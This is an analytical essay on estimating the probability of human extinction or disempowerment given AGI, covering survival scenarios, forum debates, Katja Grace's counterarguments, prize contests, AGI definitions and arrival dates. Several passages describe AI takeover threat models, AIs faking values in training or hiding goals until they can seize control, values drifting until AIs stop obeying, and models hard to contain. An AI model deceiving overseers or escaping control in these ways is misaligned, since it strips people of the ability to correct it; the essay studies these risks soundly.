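Conditioning on extremely powerful AI also makes it clearer what these people disagree about. The alignment fan thinks doom is about 3.5 times as likely overall as the moderate optimist does. Given extremely powerful AI, their estimates are 30% and 25%, so nearly all of their disagreement is about whether such AI will arrive. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan roughly agree on how likely such AI is to arrive, but the cultural plateau fan thinks it would be more than twice as dangerous. The cultural plateau fan has some hope of a ban, but is almost as gloomy as the pessimist about what would happen without one.

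Cappelen and colleagues make two slips when showing how quickly differences compound. They write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. The pessimist actually considers doom 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does, and the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. Given extremely powerful AI, the ratio for doom falls to 81. They also put the overall risk at roughly 24% to 81% for a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. The lower figure should be 32%. Given extremely powerful AI, the range is 56% to 90%.

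The table is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but it isn't evidence of how likely doom is, because the people in it are invented. Cappelen and colleagues consider a person who gives a plateau at most an 80% chance and wants to keep their overall estimate of doom below 5%. That person must give extremely powerful AI at least a 20% chance of arriving. Since 5% is a quarter of 20%, they must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then save humanity. The required confidence rises as a plateau becomes less likely, reaching 90% if the chance of a plateau is 50% and about 94% if it is 10%.

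### Stories that are still possible after AGI

The last row of the table is conditional on extremely powerful AI, not AGI, which might exist but be too weak or too scarce to threaten humanity. Suppose the moderate optimist, who gives extremely powerful AI a 25% chance, gives AGI a 40% chance and thinks extremely powerful AI can come only after it. The other 15 percentage points are then futures in which AGI arrives but never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. P(doom|AGI) is therefore 6.25% divided by 40%, or about 16%, well below the 25% in the table.

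Cappelen and colleagues would file those futures under a plateau, but they are legitimate answers to someone who asks about AGI. Whether they remain so depends on the condition:

| How humanity survives | Possible if AGI exists? | Possible if superintelligence exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build AGI | No | No |
| Governments ban AGI before it exists | No | No |
| Progress stops just above human level | Yes | No |
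| A ban after AGI prevents superintelligence | Yes | No |
| Rival AIs keep each other in check | Yes | Yes |
| AI is indifferent to humans and leaves them alone | Yes | Yes |
| AI shares human goals | Yes | Yes |
| People detect and disable dangerous AI | Yes | Yes |

Some of these stories came up when Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked Effective Altruism Forum users why they expected things to go well after AGI. yefreitor expected language models to end up "at most moderately superhuman", which might make them as dangerous as a civilisation of immortal geniuses but still leave them subject to nuclear deterrence. TheAntithesis suggested that an AGI might refuse to build a smarter successor because it could not be sure of controlling one. Colbourn replied that it would also have to stop every less cautious AGI from building one. Even if progress did stop, the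 millions of human-level AIs that Cappelen and colleagues describe would still be a threat.

A ban after AGI might be easier to agree on than a ban before it, because the danger would be less speculative. An AGI that tried to seize power and failed could serve as a warning. One forum user thought a ban after such a warning was the most plausible of several survival scenarios, but feared that the warning might involve mass starvation or war. People would also depend on AI more by then, and the ban would have to deal with systems that already existed. If those included superintelligence, people could still ban anything more powerful, but their survival would depend on the alignment or oversight of the superintelligence they had.

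If no single AI could defeat the others, they might keep each other in check. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as a limiting case of oversight and expect the balance to fail eventually, when one side gains a new capability. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) also doubt that it would last. A company can copy an AI onto all the hardware it owns, so a small lead in intelligence could grow until one system dominated. They add that even a lasting balance among competing AIs would be bad for human power and access to resources.

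Growiec and Prettner also doubt that humans would stay in charge. They distinguish futures in which AI never surpasses humans across all economically valuable work, futures in which it does but does not take control, and futures in which an aligned AI takes control. They expect competition to push companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI, since those that waited for human approval would fall behind. If they are right, oversight will at best delay the loss of human control, and survival will depend mainly on alignment.

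An AI that is indifferent to humans could still destroy them because it wanted their land or energy. Survival through indifference therefore requires that the AI have neither a wish nor a practical reason to harm people. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that if an indifferent superintelligence left Earth peacefully, AI companies would try to build a more useful one, which could still threaten humanity.

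Humanity could also survive AGI in stranger ways. AI might confine humans to something like a wildlife refuge, or people might escape to other planets. Humans could even merge with AI, though it is debatable whether humanity would then have survived. AI might also happen to fail every time it attacked, but this is more plausible over ten years than over thousands, when humans would have to be lucky many more times.

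### Colbourn's challenge

Colbourn was mainly asking people who worry about AGI but put P(doom|AGI) at only 1–10%, "What is happening in the other 90–99%?" Users of the prediction site Manifold have bet on a similar question. A follow-up post, *P(doom|AGI) is high*, offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument for an estimate of 10% or less. Colbourn's estimate was about 90%, and almost all of the remaining 10% came from exotic possibilities, such as the universe being a simulation.

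Colbourn argues that several problems are unsolved: specifying the right goals, making sure that AI learns them, preventing misuse, and coordinating the many people who will build AGI. Failure on any of these could be fatal once AI is superhuman. On this view, doom is the default, and anyone who expects humanity to survive has to explain what would prevent doom. *AI Survival Stories* also puts the burden of proof on people who expect survival. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes this as reversing the usual method of assuming that humanity will survive and then looking for ways it might not.

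The answers show how easily people forget the condition that AGI exists. A user called titotal listed eight scenarios, the first of which was that AGI would not live up to the hype. Colbourn objected that "the premise is that we have AGI", but titotal meant that AGI would exist and make too many mistakes to conquer the world. A digital copy of a flat-earther's mind, for example, would count as AGI but would be unlikely to overthrow humanity. Two of titotal's other scenarios do contradict the premise. In one, researchers abandon AGI because specialised systems work better, and in the other, nobody has enough computing power to run one. Colbourn replied that these were unlikely, but they are irrelevant to P(doom|AGI) however likely they are. The list *60+ Possible Futures* avoids this confusion by putting futures without AGI under separate headings.

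In another of titotal's scenarios, nobody can build AGI without first learning how to make AI do what people want, so any AGI that arrives will be easier to align. Colbourn doubted this would be enough, because companies release systems whose alignment is adequate only while the systems are weak.

In one of the most detailed answers, Matthew Barnett expected AI to improve without sudden jumps, so that researchers would know roughly what the next systems could do. Governments would monitor computing power, and companies would spend billions on safety to pass audits. Training would usually produce AI that behaved well, since being good is simpler than pretending to be. Some AIs would have slightly wrong values, but most would have no interest in killing everyone. AIs would eventually do nearly all the work, including management, while humans retired on generous welfare payments.

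That answer supports a low estimate only for a narrow kind of doom. Barnett gave a single-digit probability to AI suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone, but a higher one to human extinction or disempowerment in general. Colbourn then found an earlier post in which Barnett described almost the same future, except that the AIs' values drift after humans have handed over power, and the AIs eventually stop obeying. Barnett considered this "somewhat likely", though less likely than not. Because the two futures can be the same for many years, describing the good one does not rule out the bad one.

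Some respondents were not very optimistic. David Johnston thought it 99% likely that people would go on investing sensibly in control, 65% likely that this would be enough, and 70% likely that politics would then produce an acceptable outcome, which together give a 45% chance of an acceptable outcome. Evan Murphy put the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 20% if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic built AGI first and prevented anyone else from building it. If a less cautious developer built it first, or many others followed, Murphy put the chance above 50% and perhaps as high as 90%.

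The replies to the follow-up post challenged Colbourn's reasoning more directly. One was that safe goals may be a tiny fraction of all possible goals, but developers are aiming for them rather than picking at random, and the early systems that fail will be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Colbourn answered that developers must succeed on their first attempt with an AI strong enough to take over, and have not fully aligned even weak systems. The dispute is about whether lessons from weak AI will carry over to strong AI. Developers will get plenty of practice if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, but the practice may be worth little if strong systems fail in new ways, for example by hiding their goals until they can take over.

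Another reply, from titotal, was that conquering the world is extremely hard, especially for a system whose enemies have complete access to its brain. Colbourn pointed out that researchers understand very little of an AI's internal workings, even though they have access to them. He added that an AI wouldn't need to be nearly omnipotent to cause doom, because a million fast copies of a human-level hacker could destroy civilisation. But the collapse of civilisation wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

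Others objected to the demand itself. One called it an isolated demand for rigour, because nobody has a detailed technical argument for an estimate above 10% either. To show that doom is the default, Colbourn would have to show that each unsolved problem is fatal even if people solve the others. Another user, Sanjay, argued that when the future is very uncertain, a person can think doom unlikely without being able to describe what will happen instead.

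Sanjay's point holds only to the extent that the survival stories are independent. Someone who gives each of three independent stories a 60% chance should put the risk of doom at only 6.4%, even without being confident in any one of them. If all three depended on the same thing, such as AI being unable to deceive its testers, the risk could be as high as 40%. It is therefore reasonable for Colbourn to ask what the stories are and which assumptions they share, but not to ask for a single story that covers 90% of futures.

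### Katja Grace's counterarguments

Some answers to Colbourn already existed in Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which grants that people build superhuman AI, meaning AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The usual argument for doom then has three steps: such AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for humans, and AI with bad goals will probably take control of the future. Grace looks for gaps in each step and describes what the world would look like if each gap mattered.

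Grace distinguishes perfect maximisers from real systems, which pursue goals less consistently. A perfect maximiser would take any opportunity to advance its aim, so almost any aim would give it a reason to seize resources. A less consistent AI might make clever plans to increase a supermarket's profits without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains, because training never gave it that pattern of behaviour. Customers would have little reason to want a perfect maximiser if it was likely to do things they hated. Grace also thought that most demand might be for systems that do not pursue goals at all, such as image generators. That has become less plausible now that companies compete to build AI agents, but an agent that can work for days is still not necessarily a maximiser.

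Grace argues that AI may only need to get human values approximately right. Humans disagree, and a future shaped by someone else's values is usually not a catastrophe. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one, such as the dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI trained on many photographs almost never leaves it out. The comparison works if training gives an AI roughly the values its developers intended. Grace concedes that it fails if the AI learns to fake those values during training, since its real values could then be almost anything. AI might also care only about the near future, as most people do most of the time, and so have little reason to take over the world.

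The longest part of Grace's argument is that intelligence alone does not bring power. Humans rule the planet mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge, and a genius alone in the Stone Age would struggle to fetch water. Building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the exceptionally intelligent mathematician John von Neumann. The cleverest people do not run the world today either. An AI slightly smarter than von Neumann would still need money, allies and legal rights, all of which humans might withhold. Humans would also have powerful AI tools and good reason not to trust AI agents with important jobs.

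These points are most convincing for a small number of AIs that are only a little better than humans. Grace notes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, and accepts that a set of AIs as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over. The speed at which AI moves from the first level to the second is therefore crucial. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI might take minutes or decades, and Grace knew of no strong reason to expect the fastest version. Decades would give people time to get used to AI's attempts to gain power and learn how to stop them.

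Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed humanity, yet most people think of them as a manageable problem. The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who need food and air and can refuse to take part. Grace answers that people who argue for doom should then include this difference in their argument and explain why the same restraints would not apply to AI.

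Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. This conclusion would be harder to defend if the condition were superintelligence rather than AGI. A system vastly more capable than all of humanity would not need a salary, legal rights or human allies, so most of the points about power would no longer help. The points about goals would still apply, because an AI's intelligence does not determine whether it is a maximiser, how far ahead its goals extend or how close its values are to human ones.

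## What counts as AGI existing, by when, and what counts as doom

P(doom|AGI) has no definite value until a forecaster decides how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, by what date it must exist, which harms from which causes count as doom, and how soon after AGI arrives those harms must occur. The choice between AGI and superintelligence also affects the estimate.

Suppose someone puts the chance that misaligned AGI kills everyone by 2032 at one in a million. They may think nobody will build AGI by then. They may expect AGI but think only a much stronger system could defeat humanity, and that none will exist by 2032. Or they may think an AI takeover is plausible but would leave some people alive.

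To find out which of these a sceptic believed, a forum commenter proposed asking instead how likely a violent takeover by misaligned AI is, given AGI by 2032. The date applies only to AGI, defined here as AI that can replace top human experts at most non-physical tasks. A takeover in 2040 by a later, stronger system would count, and so would one that left survivors. The same sceptic could answer 20% to this question without changing any of their views.

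### The Future Fund's 15%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for arguments that changed its views about AI. Beckstead, who worked there, published the estimates that entrants had to shift. These estimates were Beckstead's own betting odds and did not come from a detailed model.

| Proposition | Estimate | Moving it this far would win $500,000 |
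|---|---|---|
| Given AGI by 2070, humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential through loss of control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% |

Entrants could win $1.5 million by moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. Since arrival and danger had separate prizes, a convincing proof that AGI was decades away could have won the top prize without changing the 15% estimate of danger. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay.

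Beckstead's 15% is conditional on AGI by 2070, so multiplying it by the 60% chance of AGI by 2100 does not give a valid 9% risk for this century. The 60% includes AGI that first arrives between 2070 and 2100, whose danger Beckstead did not estimate. Multiplying 15% by 20% to get the risk from AGI that arrives by 2043 is also unreliable, because the 15% is an average over all the AGI that might arrive by 2070, and early AGI could be more dangerous than late AGI.

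The risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 is the 15% multiplied by the probability of AGI by 2070, which is missing from the list. That probability must lie between the 20% for 2043 and the 60% for 2100, so the risk is between 3% and 9%. Beckstead describes the chance of arrival in any given year as falling gradually, to about half its starting value by 2100. If it falls in a straight line and adds up to 60% by 2100, the chance of AGI by 2043 is 20%, which matches Beckstead's figure, and the chance by 2070 is about 41%. The risk is then 15% × 41%, or about 6%.

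Extending this to 2100 requires another guess, about how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived between 2070 and 2100. About 19% of the probability falls in those years. The total is about 7% if AGI that arrives then has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and about 12% if that chance is 30%. The simple product of 9% is correct only if late AGI is exactly as dangerous as AGI that arrives earlier.

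The fund's definition of AGI also affects the 15%. Beckstead asks readers to imagine a world in which computer programs can do, for $25 an hour or less, any job that any human can do. For the purposes of the prize, AGI exists once AI systems transform the world as profoundly as such programs would, even if they don't replace every worker. Causing human extinction or drastically limiting humanity's potential automatically counts as such a transformation.

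This last clause means that no AI can destroy humanity without counting as AGI. Suppose there are 400 futures in which AI transforms the economy by 2070, and 60 of them (15%) end in catastrophe through loss of control. In ten more futures, a weaker AI escapes control and wipes out humanity before transforming the economy. Most definitions would not count those ten as futures with AGI, so the probability of catastrophe given AGI would stay at 15%. The fund's definition includes them, which raises the probability to 70 out of 410, or 17%. The clause does have the practical advantage of guaranteeing that the probability of AI destroying humanity is no higher than the probability of AGI, which forecasters would otherwise have to assume.

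The prize question's 15% covers only doom caused by humans losing control of advanced AI. Beckstead also names a second great danger, that a few people use advanced AI to gain enormous power and do lasting damage. Someone who feared only a dictator ruling the world forever with the help of perfectly obedient AGI could answer 0% to the prize question and still put P(doom|AGI) at 30%.

### How long the danger lasts

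The Future Fund set a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 2069 and humanity lost control of it in 2150, the catastrophe would count. Using the same deadline for both can make AGI look much safer than it is.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2031 to 2050, and has a 20% chance of destroying humanity ten years after it arrives. The probability of doom at any time, given AGI by 2050, is 20%. The probability of doom *by 2050*, given AGI by 2050, is only 10%, because AGI that arrives after 2040 would destroy humanity only after the deadline. Those later catastrophes, which make up the other 10%, are counted as survival.

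Paul Christiano's estimate avoids this problem by counting ten years from whenever powerful AI appears, but that window leaves out slower disasters. In one future that Matthew Barnett considered somewhat likely, AIs serve humans well at first and stop obeying only after their values have drifted. If the drift takes thirty years, that future counts as a success under Christiano's wording but could count as a catastrophe under the Future Fund's.

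A forecast with no end date needs a strict rule for which disasters count as caused by AGI. Over thousands of years, almost any disaster would come after AGI, including unrelated ones. A forecaster who counted them all would get a high P(doom|AGI) even if AGI were harmless.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, ran a successor to the prize with $225,000 in awards. Essays had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The contest kept the earlier prize's dates and cause of catastrophe but newly defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less.

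Open Philanthropy's definition depends on what AI could do, while the Future Fund's depends on what AI has done to the world. If companies took twenty years to adopt a system that could do nearly every job, AGI might exist twenty years earlier under Open Philanthropy's definition. It could then meet the 2070 deadline under that definition but miss it under the Future Fund's, so the two conditional probabilities cover different sets of futures.

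Open Philanthropy called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely" and welcomed essays about related ideas, such as human-level AI or AI that can automate scientific progress. This was sensible for a contest that rewarded insight, but it makes the entrants' risk estimates hard to compare. Two entrants could agree completely and still give different numbers, for example if one put the risk from human-level AI at 10% and the other put the risk from much stronger AI at 30%.

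The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The highest estimate was about 4.5 times the lowest for AGI's arrival and about 10 times the lowest for its danger. Multiplying the two ranges to get an overall risk of 0.5% to 22.5% would repeat the mistake of mixing 2043 with 2070. It would also assume that the same judge gave the highest estimate for both.

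Open Philanthropy's two first prizes, set at $50,000 each, went to essays on different sides of this divide. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets do not expect "aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years". This is evidence about when AGI will arrive, and it counts against good and bad AGI futures alike. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment. That bears directly on what AGI would do. An organiser commented on the announcement of the winners that the winning essays did not collectively move the judges' views "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own opinions, so the winners tended to be more sceptical of the risk than the judges were.

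### AGI that nobody releases

AGI could exist for some time before the public can use it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that staff at the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. If one of these models could do nearly all valuable work at the same cost as a human, it would meet Open Philanthropy's condition even if it were never released, but it would not meet the Future Fund's condition until it had transformed the world outside the company.

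Under most definitions, therefore, AGI would still exist if its developer kept a promise not to release it. Such a promise is at best a form of oversight, and P(doom|AGI) includes the risk that it fails. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of the model.

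Companies can also use a secret AGI to build something stronger. At a conference in November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company already used its AI to speed up work on the next generation of models. According to *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Altman denied that OpenAI let AI design its successors without human supervision. Altman added that the company could have gone further in that direction but could not be sure it was safe.

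Release still affects the risk. It gives criminals and terrorists access to the system, while secrecy leaves the system's power with a few people. A forecaster could reasonably give different probabilities for AGI that exists and AGI that anyone can use, and should specify which an estimate is about.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

A more basic objection is that the arrival of AGI is not a well-defined event, so we can't condition a probability on it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued this in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025). They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had undeniably worked and changed the world at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, because no level of capability has special significance and new technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

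Kapoor and Narayanan divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each. Some define AGI by its effects, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the system alone could settle the question. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. The most common kind relies on test scores, but developers can build systems that do well on tests without being useful for much else. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect.

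Some researchers think AGI is easier to measure. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a framework that Khoja helped develop, which put AI about halfway to AGI in October 2025. Such a score gives forecasters something definite to condition on. But Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism of tests still applies, because an AI could reach 100% without being any more dangerous than before.

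Forecasters can estimate the probability of what follows an event even if nobody recognises the event when it happens. Economists often identify the start of a recession months later, yet forecasters can estimate how many jobs a recession would eliminate. Similarly, a bet on what follows AGI can include a rule that a panel applies years later. Vagueness is a problem only if plausible rules lead to very different estimates, which a forecaster can check by making an estimate under each rule.

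Some of those who need a definite trigger have stopped using AGI as one. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI used to let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved AGI and then end Microsoft's rights to its technology. The newsletter writer natlikethat reports in *Why there is no AGI* that the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. A fixed date works for a contract, but a forecaster who conditioned only on the year 2032 would be estimating the unconditional risk.

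Kapoor and Narayanan spend much of their essay arguing that AGI would not be very dangerous. They distinguish capability, what a system can do when given a task, from power, its ability to change the world. They argue that humans decide how much power to give an AI and can supervise even a very capable one. Companies will have good commercial reasons to do so, and regulators can add others. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, because costs, data collection and researchers' habits slow AI research. Anyone who accepts these points should have a low P(doom|AGI), which implies that the question makes sense.

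Events since then have given this argument mixed support. OpenAI and Anthropic have held back powerful models, as one would expect if companies dislike deploying AI they cannot supervise. But Mills's sources say that in internal tests the models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control. If they are right, people may not always be able to choose how much power a capable system has.

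At a conference in December 2024, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He expected many of the dangers to come during "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence, Heath reported for The Verge. This is a reason to condition on something stronger than AGI, or at least to count harm from the systems that follow it.

### If AGI already exists

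Several prominent people think AGI is already here. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had "already been achieved". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, notes that no definition is universally accepted and that recent research papers disagreed with Huang. Huang's claim relied on defining AGI as an AI that could build a $1 billion company, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says we've achieved AGI*, a summary of Kahn's article. An AI might do that with one popular app and still be unable to do most human jobs.

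OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a post in which Huang credited Astra with achieving AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

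In August, Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported Altman's estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. In November, a video clip spread online in which Altman seemed to make that declaration. According to 金融界, people had taken the clip out of context, and Altman was explaining that no clear line separates a world without AGI from a world with it.

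For anyone who agrees with Huang, P(AGI) is 100%, and the conditional and unconditional probabilities are the same. A stricter threshold separates them again. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, in 100 of which AI destroys humanity, and suppose that only superintelligence can do this:

| Threshold | Futures that reach it | Futures with doom | Probability of doom given the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
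| AI as capable as GPT-6 Astra | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Superintelligence | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row, and only the number of safe futures included in the calculation changes. If Astra counts as AGI, the 600 futures in which nobody builds superintelligence legitimately count as surviving AGI. They are excluded when the condition is superintelligence, which does not exist yet. According to Mills, even the companies' internal models had not far surpassed humans in virtually every field as of November 2026.

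Critics who deny that AGI has arrived may be using a threshold closer to the bottom of the table. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for switching from a definition of AGI he helped develop to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. A strict definition is acceptable as long as people apply it consistently. Someone who denies that Astra is AGI cannot cite humanity's survival of Astra as evidence that AGI is safe.

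Many of the warnings about AGI were about much stronger systems than Astra and periods of decades. A few uneventful months with Astra are therefore little evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, though people who say that AGI is here may take them that way. Calling Astra AGI also doesn't imply that it is safe. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that, on the day of Huang's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

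Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by the end of November, Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. A forecaster could similarly estimate the risk at each step, given that AI reaches it, without having to decide which step counts as AGI.

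## How supposing AGI changes the other estimates

Supposing AGI means considering only the futures in which it arrives. These futures have their own typical arrival dates, technical methods, builders and levels of preparation. Someone who supposes AGI should therefore revise their beliefs about all of these, rather than add an AGI to today's world with its current companies, laws and safety techniques.

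*Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord's essay for the research group Forethought, describes how different the world could be depending on when transformative AI arrives. If AI transformed the world by 2028, Ord would bet that a company had "recklessly got recursive self-improvement going", meaning that its AI was improving itself in a fast feedback loop. If it happened in 2035, other companies might be in the lead, using technology that nobody has invented yet. China might make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and mass unemployment might have changed what voters want from regulators. Ord's median date is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away. Someone this uncertain about the date has to average the probability of catastrophe over very different worlds.

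### An average over arrival dates

If AGI can arrive either early or late, the average is:

P(doom|AGI) = P(early|AGI) × P(doom|early) + P(late|AGI) × P(doom|late)

Suppose a forecaster gives early AGI a 50% chance, late AGI 30% and no AGI 20%. The forecaster thinks early AGI would have a 40% chance of ending in doom and late AGI only 10%, because people would be better prepared by then. The total chance of AGI is 80%, so supposing that AGI arrives raises the chance of early arrival from 50% to 50/80, or 62.5%. P(doom|AGI) is then 62.5% × 40% + 37.5% × 10%, or about 29%.

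The next table shows what happens if the forecaster changes their mind about arrival but still thinks early AGI carries a 40% risk and late AGI a 10% risk.

| New belief about arrival | Early | Late | Never | AI doom overall | P(doom\|AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 23% | 29% |
| AGI will probably take longer | 20% | 50% | 30% | 13% | 19% |
| AGI is half as likely at either date | 25% | 15% | 60% | 11.5% | 29% |
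| AGI will come early or not at all | 50% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

In the second row, P(doom|AGI) falls because a larger share of the AGI futures are late. The third row has the lowest overall risk, but P(doom|AGI) stays at 29% because early and late AGI become less likely by the same proportion. The last row might describe someone who decides that if current methods fail, nobody will ever find better ones. Their estimate of overall risk falls slightly, but P(doom|AGI) rises to 40% because the futures they ruled out were the safer ones.

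An argument that AGI is unlikely can therefore raise P(doom|AGI), lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which AGI futures it rules out. Someone who believes that language models will never become AGI could fall in any of the last three rows. An argument that AGI will arrive later changes P(doom|AGI) only if the danger depends on when AGI arrives. If early and late AGI were equally dangerous, P(doom|AGI) would be the same in every row.

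### Soares on AGI after 2070

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the date matters a great deal. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, put the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave 77% for the same argument. He gave an 85% chance that by 2070 it would be feasible to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks. If so, he gave a 95% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones, and then a 95% chance that the unsafe ones would disempower humanity. Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because of a general problem with multi-step estimates.

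Most of Soares's remaining hope came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect". Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if AGI arrived after 2070, and a summary of the reply says Soares would give humanity "much better odds".

In Soares's estimate, having more time than expected means that AGI does not arrive by 2070. Excluding that scenario raises the estimate from 77% to about 90% (95% × 95%). But if AGI arrives after 2070, the extra time is a reason to expect survival *given* AGI, so without the 2070 deadline the conditional estimate should be somewhat below 90%.

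Soares's P(doom|AGI) can't be far below his estimate for AGI that arrives by 2070, because he gave later arrival at most a 15% chance. Even if AGI were certain to arrive eventually, and late AGI were certain to be safe, his P(doom|AGI) would fall only to 77%. Someone who agreed with Soares about early AGI but expected AGI after 2070 could be much more hopeful. If they gave late arrival an 80% chance and late AGI a 40% chance of ending in doom, their P(doom|AGI) would be 50%.

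### Putting numbers on the dates

Estimates of how the danger varies with the date are rare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) noted that researchers had spent much more effort on predicting when AGI would arrive than on which date would be safest. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the risk depends on timelines, and invited people to post their own estimates. One reply gave these:

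| AGI arrives | Probability | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The weighted average is about 50%. The reply explained the gentle slope by dividing the other 50% into three kinds of success. In the first (10%), alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so the date hardly matters. In the second (20%), researchers succeed through hard technical work, which extra years would help. The third (20%) also requires strong coordination between governments or companies. Delay might help there too, but it might also put less cautious people in the lead.

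Many people now expect AGI much sooner than these probabilities imply. Someone who kept the right-hand column but gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% in the 2030s, 15% in 2040–2060 and 5% later would get a P(doom|AGI) of 56%, a change of only about six percentage points.

More recent estimates depend on preparation rather than on when AGI arrives. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures by the amount of political will and the time it buys for safety work. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7%, if international cooperation buys about ten years, to 75%, if developers make almost no effort. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) that P(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a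 mediocre team in a hurry.

Greenblatt's range of 68 points is much wider than the 20-point gap between the estimates for the earliest and latest dates in the 2022 reply. The comparison is loose because these are different people's guesses, but it fits the idea that a later date helps mainly by allowing more preparation, and that ten more years would lower the risk little if nobody worked on safety.

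### Why later AGI might be worse

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI automates all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower at the later dates, because more people and money will have gone into safety, and other sciences will have had longer to produce useful ideas.

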